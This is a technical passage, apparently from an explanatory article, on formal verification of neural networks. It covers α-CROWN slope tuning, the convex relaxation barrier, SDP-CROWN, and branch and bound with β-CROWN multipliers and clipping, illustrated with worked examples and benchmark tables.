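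Vorobyov and Ilyushin's early branch-and-bound runs showed a 27-fold advantage for sharding because of an error in the comparison. On one processor, α,β-CROWN automatically enlarged its batches, while the sharded version kept them fixed, so the two processed different workloads. The advantage disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that forces both to process the same subproblems.

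In the three tests that involve tuned slopes, sharding the weights saved at most 3% of memory. On the digit classifier and the large photograph network, it used slightly more memory than a single processor because gathering the weights takes extra memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call splitting the slopes themselves the critical next step. This looks feasible for hidden limits because the backward passes for different neurons in a layer are independent, so each processor could take some of the neurons along with their slopes and stored coefficients.

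## How close can the tuned bound come to the true minimum?

For the two identical neurons, even the best slope leaves the bound at −0.5, below the true minimum of 0. In larger networks, gradient ascent may also stop before it finds the best slopes. The best slopes reach the LP bound, so the gap between the LP bound and the true minimum comes from the relaxation, and any gap between the tuned bound and the LP bound comes from incomplete optimization.

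### The best slopes give the LP bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) connected CROWN's backward pass to the dual of the linear program (LP) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Wang and colleagues state as a corollary that, with l and u fixed, the best slopes give exactly the LP bound.

A linear-programming solver proves its optimum by adding up constraints with non-negative weights. For an unstable ReLU with input z, output y and positive coefficient A, the two lower constraints are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Weighting them by μ and γ, which must add up to A, gives A·y ≥ γz. This is the same as A·y ≥ A·αz with α = γ/(μ + γ), so the solver's proof is a backward pass with that slope. Conversely, a backward pass with slope α is a proof with weights (1 − α)A and αA. The best backward pass therefore gives the same bound as the solver.

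This holds for the two identical neurons. With ReLU outputs y₁ and y₂, the program minimizes y₁ − y₂ subject to y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x and y₂ ≤ x/2 + 1/2. For a given x, the smallest value of y₁ − y₂ is max(0, x) − x/2 − 1/2 = |x|/2 − 1/2, which has its minimum of −0.5 at x = 0. In the solver's proof, y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ x each have weight one half, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues state that the tuned bound equals the linear program's bound for any fixed limits, but this can fail when l and u are tighter than the relaxation can prove. Let h = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, and let f = −ReLU(h). Suppose an exact solver gives the limits −0.1 and 0.1 for h, so the chord is 0.5h + 0.05. The relaxed first layer still allows h to reach 0.5, so the best backward pass gives a bound of −0.3. The linear program gives −0.1 because it combines the chord with the constraint ReLU(h) ≥ h,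 which forces h to be at most 0.1. A backward pass never uses both the chord and a lower line on the same ReLU.

This doesn't happen when l and u come from CROWN or α-CROWN passes, because the relaxed earlier layers already keep every pre-activation between its limits. It could happen with the mixed-integer limits that Wang and colleagues computed for some small digit classifiers.

### Where gradient ascent can get stuck

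Xu and colleagues write the final linear function as a product that alternates weight matrices with matrices of slopes, so the bound need not be concave even when l and u are fixed. The repaired DeepPoly example had the bound 1 − 2α₁α₃, with α₁ = α₂. This bound is 1 at both α₁ = 1, α₃ = 0 and α₁ = 0, α₃ = 1, but it is 0.5 at their midpoint, α₁ = α₃ = 0.5, so it is not concave.

In that example the search still reached the true minimum. A small change to the network is enough to trap it. Add 0.2 to z₃, so that z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + 0.2, and keep the target ReLU(z₃) + 1. The true minimum is now 1.2. CROWN's slopes are again all 1, the limits on z₃ are −1.8 and 3.2, and the bound is

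1 + α₃(0.2 − 2α₁).

The best slopes, α₁ = 0 and α₃ = 1, give exactly 1.2. Gradient ascent from CROWN's slopes with a constant step of 0.1 goes somewhere else:

| Step | α₁ = α₂ | α₃ | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.615 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 and later | 0.615 | 0 | 1 |

At step 8 the slope α₃ reaches 0. This makes the coefficients on both first-layer ReLUs 0, so α₁ and α₂ get no gradient. The derivative for α₃ is negative because z₃ is negative in the relaxed network while α₁ is above 0.1. Raising α₃ would help only after α₁ has fallen below that value, but α₁ cannot fall while α₃ is 0, so the search stays at 1 however many steps it takes.

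The linear program has no such trap because its dual is concave in the weights (1 − α)A and αA. When A is 0, both weights are 0 for any α, so the solver can in effect freely choose a new α₁ as it raises the weight on z₃. Tuning the hidden limits also removes the trap, because the lower limit of z₃ then rises to 0.2 and the neuron becomes stable. A different start, such as DeepPoly's rule of slope 0 for ties, removes it too, because α₁ and α₂ would then begin at their best values.

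Kinks cause a smaller loss. For the two identical neurons, it was 0.1 with a constant step of 0.2. A shrinking step removes this loss but does not help with the trap described above.

It is unclear how often the search ends at poor slopes on trained networks. Wang and colleagues do not measure this, but their comparison with linear programming gives indirect evidence. α-CROWN and the linear program tied on all seven networks when they used the same hidden-layer bounds. α-CROWN took between 1.6 and 5.5 seconds per image on average, and the linear program took between 40 and 1,451 seconds.

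This suggests that the final slopes were close to the best ones, though the test is coarse. An image counts as verified if its bound is positive, so a small shortfall changes the count only for borderline images. Xu and colleagues' plot showed a slight gap between the two bounds. Neither comparison can detect poor slopes used to compute the hidden limits, because the linear program used the same limits.

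### What separate triangles lose

For the two identical neurons, the linear program reaches its optimum at x = 0 with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5. In the real network, both ReLUs receive the same input and so have the same output. The unequal values are feasible in the linear program because each lies inside its own triangle and no constraint requires them to be equal.

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that replaces each activation function with its own convex region, including Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and α-CROWN. They prove that, under mild conditions, the relaxed problem, its dual and the dual of the original problem all have the same optimal value. Dvijotham and others proposed the last of these in 2018. Its bound is no tighter, even though it keeps the exact ReLUs and relaxes no activation explicitly.

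To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the optimum of this relaxation. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), some trained normally and some trained for robustness. They compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's faster method and from projected gradient attacks.

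The largest radius ε that the optimum could certify was only slightly larger than that of Wong and Kolter's method, while the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times larger. The true limit lies in between, so part of that gap may reflect weak attacks. For robust error, the share of images that some small change can make the network misclassify, mixed-integer programming also gave exact answers on some networks, and the optimum still did not close much of the gap. The relaxation therefore causes much of the looseness, at least on the networks with exact answers.

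One way past the barrier is to constrain several ReLUs together. For the two identical neurons, adding the constraint y₁ = y₂ raises the linear program's optimum to 0. Verifiers such as kPoly and PRIMA compute joint constraints for small groups of neurons. These constraints help because neurons that share inputs cannot reach every combination of pre-activation values within their limits. If they could, the separate triangles would already form the tightest convex region for the whole layer.

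*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but bounds the neuron's output in terms of its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. For example, if y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs are between −1 and 1, the chord gives y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. But y ≤ 1 + x₁ also holds, because x₂ is at most 1 and 1 + x₁ is never negative. Likewise, y ≤ 1 + x₂. The chord is the average of these two bounds, so using both is tighter. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the chord allows y to be 1, while the second bound forces it to be 0, its true value. In experiments on a public set of benchmark networks, the paper's fast propagation algorithm gave better results than the best possible method limited by the convex relaxation barrier.

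Wang and colleagues tested verifiers including PRIMA and SDP-FO on seven networks. SDP-FO uses semidefinite programming, which treats products of neuron values as extra variables and requires the matrix of these products to have no negative eigenvalues. This constraint links all the neurons at once. The table shows the percentage of images verified, and the last column gives the percentage that withstood an attack, which no sound verifier can exceed.

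| Network | α-CROWN | PRIMA | SDP-FO | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 76.5 |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 38.0 | 32.8 | 65.0 |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 46.0 | 63.5 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 36.0 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 50.0 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0 | 37.5 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
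| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.5 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 57.5 |

PRIMA closes between 38% and 53% of the gap between α-CROWN and the attack, averaging between 5 and 344 seconds per image. SDP-FO is tighter in theory than the triangle relaxation, but it verified fewer images than α-CROWN on CNN-A-Adv-4 and needed more than 20 hours per image. Wang and colleagues say it sometimes has trouble converging. They copied its figures from the original SDP-FO paper, so the test images may differ. The other common way to close the gap is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases.

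### What the box around the pre-activations loses

Chiu and colleagues divide the looseness of a bound-propagation method into two parts. Functional loss comes from the choice of lines over the region where they must hold, and geometric loss comes from that region being larger than the set of values the neurons can take. Within a layer, α-CROWN has no functional loss because its best lines are exact over the box of pre-activations, so all of its loss there is geometric.

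The geometric loss is especially large when the input region is a Euclidean ball, which limits the length of the input change rather than the change to each coordinate. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For a digit image with 784 pixels, this factor is 28.

α-CROWN still minimizes the final linear function over the ball itself, not over the box, but the lines it uses for the ReLUs must hold over the whole box. Suppose that 784 neurons each receive one input coordinate, that the input lies in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and that

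f(x) = −(ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₇₈₄)).

The true minimum is −28, reached when every coordinate is 1/28. Each neuron's input can range from −1 to 1, so α-CROWN uses the chord xᵢ/2 + 1/2 for each neuron. The constants add up to −392 and the linear part is −14 at its worst point in the ball, which gives a bound of −406. All the coefficients are negative, so there are no slopes to tune.

### Tuning more than the slopes

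Chiu, Chen and others proposed SDP-CROWN in 2025 to reduce this loss while keeping the backward pass. It keeps α-CROWN's slopes but computes a better constant for each layer by bounding the pre-activations with a ball as well as a box.

In the example, the slope of each line stays at 1/2. The gap between ReLU(xᵢ) and xᵢ/2 is |xᵢ|/2, so the constant must cover the largest possible sum of these gaps. That sum can reach 392 over the box but only 14 over the ball, where the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most 28. Replacing 392 with 14 gives a bound of −14 − 14 = −28, which is exact.

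SDP-CROWN finds the constant with an extra parameter λ. For any positive λ,

|x|/2 ≤ λx²/2 + 1/(8λ).

The squares sum to at most 1, so adding this up over all 784 neurons gives a constant of λ/2 + 98/λ. Every positive λ gives a valid constant, just as every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line. The constant is 98.5 at λ = 1, 17.5 at λ = 7, and 14 at the best choice, λ = 14. The program tunes λ by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

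SDP-CROWN works best on Lipschitz-regularized networks, which are trained to limit how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. On other networks it loses tightness after the first weight matrix. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. For example, let z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂, with x in a disc of radius 1. The possible values of (z₁, z₂) form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, because the two neurons are nearly copies of each other. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a circle ten times as wide as the ellipse in its thin direction.

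Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape. It requires the lines to hold only for pre-activations of the form Wx + b, where W and b are the layer's weights and biases and x lies in the ellipsoid from the previous layer. When the input set is a Euclidean ball, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. Errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones.

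The method also makes the slopes freer. α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN take each slope from α or from the chord, but here a slope can be any number, and a formula supplies a constant that keeps the line valid. The formula has four more sets of parameters, which gradient ascent tunes together with the slopes:

- λ, now with a separate value for each neuron
- τ, which sets how much the proof relies on each neuron's chord
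- η, which sets how much it relies on the axis-aligned ellipsoid
- l, a set of scaling factors that makes the next step less wasteful

The exact calculation requires a large matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, and checking this at every step takes a lot of computation. The method uses a faster test that is sufficient but not necessary. If every diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The factors l rescale the entries first, so that more matrices pass. In convolutional layers most entries are zero, and the program computes only the nonzero ones.

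Chiu and colleagues tested five networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images, all trained without Lipschitz regularization, using Euclidean balls as input regions. The table shows the percentage of images that each method verified without branch and bound.

| Network | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-small NOR | 3 | 42 | 69 | 98 |
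| Digits, CNN-small ADV | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 98.5 |
| Photographs, CNN-small NOR | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv4 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 53 |

The new method gains 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier verifier on each network, including verifiers that use branch and bound. It takes 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with about 2.5 for α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues applied the tilted-shape constraint only in the first layer of these five networks, so most of the potential gain in later layers is untested.

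On the nine Lipschitz-regularized networks in the same study, the new method beat SDP-CROWN by 2 to 11.5 points. The α-CROWN results show how much the box can weaken verification. On one small convolutional digit network, α-CROWN verified no images, while multiplying together bounds on how much each layer can stretch its input verified 77.5%. This multiplication takes a tenth of a second, but it verified no images on the five networks without regularization.

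Chiu and colleagues report these gains only for Euclidean balls. They extend their formula to other input regions, including boxes, but report no experiments on them, so it is unclear whether the method would improve on α-CROWN for the boxes used in most of the other tests described here. Their implementation supports only ReLU networks and uses one layer's weights at a time.

### Rounding

All of these bounds assume exact arithmetic. A graphics processor usually works with 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits. Near 100, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000008 apart. If the last step of a backward pass adds terms near 100 in size that nearly cancel, the computed bound may be 0.000001 when the exact bound is below zero, and the verifier would report an invalid proof.

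Tuning makes bounds this close to zero more likely, because a verifier that stops as soon as the bound passes zero often stops just above it. Requiring the bound to exceed a small positive margin reduces the risk, but it restores the guarantee only if the margin is larger than the total rounding error, so that error must also be bounded.

A program can do this by rounding every operation in the safe direction, downward for lower bounds and upward for upper bounds. The search only chooses the slopes, so it can use ordinary rounding. The program would then only need to save the final slopes and repeat the backward passes once with safe rounding, including the passes for the hidden limits. Repeating the passes in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is simpler and makes the errors about 500 million times smaller, but it does not prove that the remaining errors are harmless.

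## How much does slope tuning help branch and bound?

Even with the best slope, the bound for the two identical neurons stays at −0.5, so α-CROWN alone cannot prove that their difference is never negative. Branch and bound can, because it splits the region into cases, bounds each one separately, and takes the lowest result as the bound for the whole region. A hard property can need tens of thousands of cases, so the verifier needs bounds that are quick to compute and tight enough to settle many cases without further splitting.

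### What a split does to a slope

To split an unstable ReLU, the verifier separates the inputs with z ≥ 0 from those with z < 0. The ReLU returns z in the first case, so its slope is 1, and returns 0 in the second, so its slope is 0. The chord disappears in both cases, and the neuron has no slope left to tune. Each case is a new verification problem, called a subproblem, and the verifier can split its remaining unstable neurons in the same way.

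Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on the interval from −1 to 1 again, and split the second neuron, which has coefficient −1. The first neuron keeps its free slope α:

| Subproblem | Linear lower bound on f | Best α | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| second neuron on | (α − 1)x | 1 | 0 |
| second neuron off | αx | 0 | 0 |

Both bounds are 0, so a single split proves the property. The two subproblems need opposite slopes for the same neuron, so each keeps its own set of slopes.

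Splitting the first neuron instead gives a looser bound. The on case gives x − (x/2 + 1/2) and the off case gives −(x/2 + 1/2), and both can be as low as −1. This neuron has a positive coefficient, so if the hidden limits stay the same and the backward pass ignores the sign of z in each case, fixing its slope at 1 or 0 only removes options. The bound from before the split is still valid in both subproblems, so a verifier can keep −0.5, but the split doesn't improve it.

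### Bounding many subproblems at once

Xu and colleagues keep a pool of unsettled subproblems and repeat the same round until the pool is empty or they find a violation:

1. Take a batch of subproblems from the pool, up to 400 on their smallest network and 200 on the other two.
2. Choose one unstable ReLU in each subproblem and split it.
3. Tune the slopes of all the new subproblems together on the graphics processor.
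4. Discard the subproblems whose bound is now zero or more, and return the others to the pool.

Step 2 uses BaBSR, a rule from earlier work that estimates how much each possible split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate.

Each subproblem gets at most 10 gradient steps, compared with 100 for the first bound on a property, so the starting slopes matter. The natural choice is the final slopes of the parent, the subproblem before the split, because the split changes only one neuron. In the example, the parent ends at α = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, both children reach their best slopes, 1 and 0, in five steps. In the off case, starting from CROWN's slope of 1 would take ten steps. Xu and colleagues do not specify where a subproblem's slopes start.

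### What the ablation found

Xu and colleagues tested three convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images and were trained to be robust to small input changes. The networks have 3,172 ReLUs (Base), 6,244 (Wide) and 3,756 (Deep). Each property to verify is that no input in a small box around an image scores higher for one chosen wrong label than for the correct one. Each method ran on one CPU core, plus one GTX 1080 Ti GPU if it could use one, with a one-hour limit per property.

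The baseline also uses the BaBSR rule, but solves a linear program for every subproblem. The properties for the Base network are divided into easy (under 800 seconds), medium (800 to 2,400) and hard (more than 2,400) sets, based on how long this baseline took. Xu and colleagues switched slope tuning and batching on and off to find out which part of their method mattered. The table gives the average time per property in seconds.

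| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, untuned slopes | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Branch and bound with batches of untuned bounds was slower than with linear programs on every set. Xu and colleagues explain that these bounds are so loose that more splits barely raise them. Tuning without batches was 2 to 10 times as fast as the baseline. Adding batches made the tuned version another 2 to 9 times as fast, so batching helped only once the bounds were tight enough to settle subproblems.

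Slope tuning speeds up branch and bound by making each subproblem faster to process. On the easy set, the linear-program baseline examined an average of 585 subproblems per property, at about 0.9 seconds each. The tuned version examined 2,589, but at less than 0.005 seconds each. A better splitting rule alone did not produce this speedup. GNN-online, a verifier that picks its splits with a trained neural network, needed only 269 subproblems on the same set but took 207 seconds because it still solves linear programs.

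The tuned version includes optimized slopes for the hidden limits, so the ablation does not separate the benefit of tighter hidden limits from that of better slopes in the final pass. The one-hour timeout also caps the results on the harder sets. The baseline failed to finish half of the Wide properties, and its average would presumably be higher with more time.

A fairer rival is the Lagrangian decomposition method of Bunel and others, which also runs on a graphics processor and uses the same splitting rule. The gap there is much smaller:

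| Property set | Rival: seconds | Rival: timeouts | Tuned slopes: seconds | Tuned slopes: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 16 | 0% | 12 | 0% |
| Base, medium | 52 | 0.4% | 42 | 0% |
| Base, hard | 628 | 13.4% | 634 | 13.0% |
| Wide | 511 | 11.4% | 375 | 8.5% |
| Deep | 230 | 4.4% | 82 | 1.6% |

The advantage disappeared on the hard set, where both methods examined more than 90,000 subproblems per property on average and ran out of time about equally often. It was largest on the Deep network, where the tuned method needed 1,439 subproblems and the other method needed 6,721. Deep has the most layers, so tuning the hidden-layer bounds may have helped it most, but the experiment does not test this.

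### Contradictory splits

The backward pass sets the slope of a split neuron to 1 or 0 and then minimizes over the whole input box, including inputs that do not belong to the subproblem. Xu and colleagues use the two identical neurons to prove that this can make branch and bound incomplete. They split both neurons, which gives four subproblems:

| First neuron | Second neuron | f in this subproblem | Bound over the whole box |
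|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x − x | 0 |
| off | off | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 0 − x | −1 |
| on | off | x − 0 | −1 |

The last two subproblems are infeasible because both neurons receive x, which cannot be positive and negative at once. The pass bounds them anyway and returns −1. No unstable neurons remain to split and no slopes remain to tune, so the verifier never proves the property, even though it is true.

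Their proof assumes that the search splits both neurons, but the first table in this section shows that splitting only the second would have settled the property. In any network with one hidden layer, it is enough to split the neurons with negative coefficients. A term −|A|·ReLU(z) equals the smaller of 0 and −|A|z, so splitting all of these neurons leaves only linear terms and positive multiples of ReLUs. The resulting functions are convex, and the best slopes bound them exactly even over the whole box. This argument does not extend to deeper networks because it needs every z to be a linear function of the input. A search that chooses neurons using estimates may also split the wrong one first. If it starts with the first neuron here, it ends up with the contradictory subproblems.

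A linear program removes the problem because its constraints can include the split conditions. In the third row, solving it shows that only x = 0 satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, where f is 0. When no input satisfies the constraints, the solver reports this and the verifier drops the subproblem. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound becomes complete if a linear program detects every contradictory subproblem that has no neurons left to split.

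The verifier calls the solver only after 12,000 subproblems have accumulated. If the solver settles a subproblem, the verifier tries its parent next. Settling the parent removes every subproblem below it in the search tree.

### One multiplier per split

β-CROWN, from Wang and colleagues, builds the split conditions into the backward pass. Each split neuron gets a multiplier β, which may be any number that is zero or more.

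Suppose that a subproblem has z ≥ 0. On its inputs, −βz is zero or negative, so

f(x) ≥ f(x) − βz(x).

Any lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound on f within the subproblem. For inputs outside the subproblem, z is negative, so −βz is positive and raises the function only where its value does not matter. For an off split, the program adds +βz instead. This changes only one number per split in the backward pass: after the pass goes through the ReLU, the program subtracts β from the neuron's coefficient for an on split and adds β for an off split.

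For the contradictory subproblem with the first neuron off and the second on, the function to minimize becomes

−x + β₁x − β₂x = (β₁ − β₂ − 1)x.

The bound is −1 when both multipliers are 0, as before. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 makes the function 0 everywhere, which raises the bound to 0, so the verifier can discard the subproblem without solving a linear program.

If no input satisfies the splits, the bound can grow without limit. For example, suppose one neuron receives x and another x − 0.5, and the search has set the first off and the second on. Using the same β for both adds βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β to the bound. As β increases, the bound eventually passes zero, and the verifier drops the subproblem as it does any other it has settled.

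Gradient ascent tunes β and the slopes together. The derivative of the bound with respect to β is −z̃(x*) for an on split and z̃(x*) for an off split, where z̃(x*) is the neuron's value at the worst input of the relaxed network. Each β therefore rises when the worst input violates its split and falls when the input satisfies it. After each step the program resets negative β values to 0. Any nonnegative β gives a sound bound, and β = 0 gives the α-CROWN bound.

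### How much the multipliers gained

Wang and colleagues ran their verifier on the Base, Wide and Deep networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour. The closest comparison with the method of Xu and colleagues uses the BaBSR splitting rule for both:

| Network | Without β: seconds | Subproblems | Timeouts | With β: seconds | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
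| Wide | 496 | 80,520 | 9% | 118 | 217,691 | 3% |
| Deep | 106 | 2,455 | 1% | 6 | 205 | 0% |

Tighter bounds normally mean fewer subproblems, and on Deep the number fell to a twelfth. On Base it rose more than fourfold while the total time fell by two thirds, so each subproblem took about a thirteenth of the time. Much of the gain on Base must therefore come from processing each subproblem faster. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation per subproblem by reusing most of the hidden-layer bounds from before the search and by avoiding linear programs. They also took the older method's figures from its authors and do not establish that the hardware matched. The table compares two complete verifiers, and the multipliers account for only part of the difference.

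The choice of split also matters. With a rule called FSB, which tests the most promising splits by computing their bounds, the average time on Base fell from 226 to 118 seconds and timeouts fell from 6% to 3%.

If the search stops early, the lowest bound among the subproblems is still a valid bound. Wang and colleagues used this to test how much branch and bound improves on a single α-CROWN run. The table shows the percentage of 200 images that each method verified.

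| Network | α-CROWN | With splits and β | Withstood attack | Seconds per image, with splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 21.1 |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 11.6 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 36.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 5.8 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 5.6 |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 49.6 |
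| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.5 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 5.9 |

Splitting in β-CROWN closes 49% to 90% of the gap between α-CROWN and the attack, while PRIMA closed 38% to 53%. Each β-CROWN subproblem is still limited by the convex relaxation barrier, but the verifier processes so many of them that it usually closes more of the gap than PRIMA.

### Which slopes the verifier still tunes

Once the hidden-layer bounds are frozen, the slopes used to compute them no longer have any effect. β-CROWN then tunes only the final pass's slopes and the multipliers in each subproblem, which also saves memory.

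Branch and bound can split the input box instead of ReLUs, as α,β-CROWN does in the control problems that Li and colleagues describe. A common rule halves the box along the coordinate i with the largest product of |aᵢ| and box width, where aᵢ is the coefficient of that coordinate in the final linear function. A neuron then loses its tunable slope only when the smaller box makes it stable. For the two identical neurons, cutting the interval at 0 makes both neurons stable in each half, and f is exactly 0 on both sides.

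Input splits keep each subproblem a box, so they need no multipliers and cannot contradict each other. However, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Bunel and others, who found that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A controller may have only a few inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split ReLUs.

### Tuned limits in a mixed-integer solver

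A mixed-integer solver performs its own branch and bound. It describes an unstable ReLU with input z and output y by four constraints and a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These constraints force y = z when s = 1 (the ReLU is on) and y = 0 when s = 0 (the ReLU is off). The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation, and then branches on s.

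The hidden limits l and u are constants in the solver's problem, and any sound limits work, so a verifier can compute them with α-CROWN before it calls the solver. Tighter limits raise the solver's first bound and make some neurons stable, which removes their variables. In the earlier example with f = −ReLU(h), the solver needs a variable for h with CROWN's limits but not with the tuned ones.

The saving matters because the number of possible cases doubles with every variable. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the mixed-integer verifier MIPplanet averaged 1,462 seconds on the easy Base properties and timed out on 16.5% of them. But it chose its splits at random and ran without tuned bounds, so the result does not measure how much α-CROWN's bounds could help.

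### Refreshing the hidden limits

If the hidden-layer bounds stay fixed, they get looser relative to the true ranges as the search goes deeper. A subproblem with twenty splits covers a small part of the input box, but its chords are still the ones fitted to the whole box. Recomputing every bound in every subproblem is too slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, tightens the bounds with less computation by reusing linear functions the verifier has already computed.

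These functions give two kinds of constraint. If the final pass has shown that f(x) ≥ a·x + c, a violation can occur only where a·x + c ≤ 0, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the box. The second kind comes from splits. If a subproblem has z ≥ 0 and a backward pass has bounded z from above by a linear function of x, that function must also be at least 0.

The simpler method, relaxed clipping, uses such a constraint to shrink the input box. For each coordinate, it sets all the others to the values that minimize a·x, then solves for the most extreme value the coordinate can take under the constraint. This takes one formula per coordinate and no solver.

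On the DeepPoly network whose proof failed with slopes of 1, clipping once and rerunning CROWN proves the property without slope tuning or splitting. The failed proof's final bound was 2p + 1, with p and q between −1 and 1. A violation requires 2p + 1 ≤ 0, or p ≤ −0.5, so clipping removes three quarters of the box. On the remainder, z₁ = p + q and z₂ = p − q both lie between −2 and 0.5. The area rule therefore assigns both neurons slope 0, which makes z₃ stable and gives a new bound of 1.

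Complete clipping tightens the limits of selected hidden neurons directly. Suppose that a neuron satisfies z ≥ a·x + c, and that g·x + h ≤ 0 holds throughout the subproblem. For a box with center x₀ and half-widths εⱼ, the new lower limit is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

(a + βg)·x₀ − (ε₁|a₁ + βg₁| + … + εₙ|aₙ + βgₙ|) + c + βh.

This applies the β-CROWN idea with a hidden neuron as the target and a single multiplier, β. Because only β varies, the program can find the exact maximum on a graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues report that this is about 880 times as fast as Gurobi, a standard linear-programming solver, at comparable accuracy.

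They timed the method on three control tasks, and the largest gains came from complete clipping:

| Task | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Quadrotor-2D | timeout | 209,504 s | 78,818 s |
| Quadrotor-2D, large | timeout | timeout | 104,614 s |

The quadrotor proofs still took between 22 and 58 hours. Zhou and colleagues also report up to 96% fewer subproblems on a benchmark set on neural controller stability. Fewer subproblems do not always save time. On one of three other benchmark sets they plotted, relaxed clipping cut the time from 1,581 to 1,194 seconds, but complete clipping raised it to 2,846.
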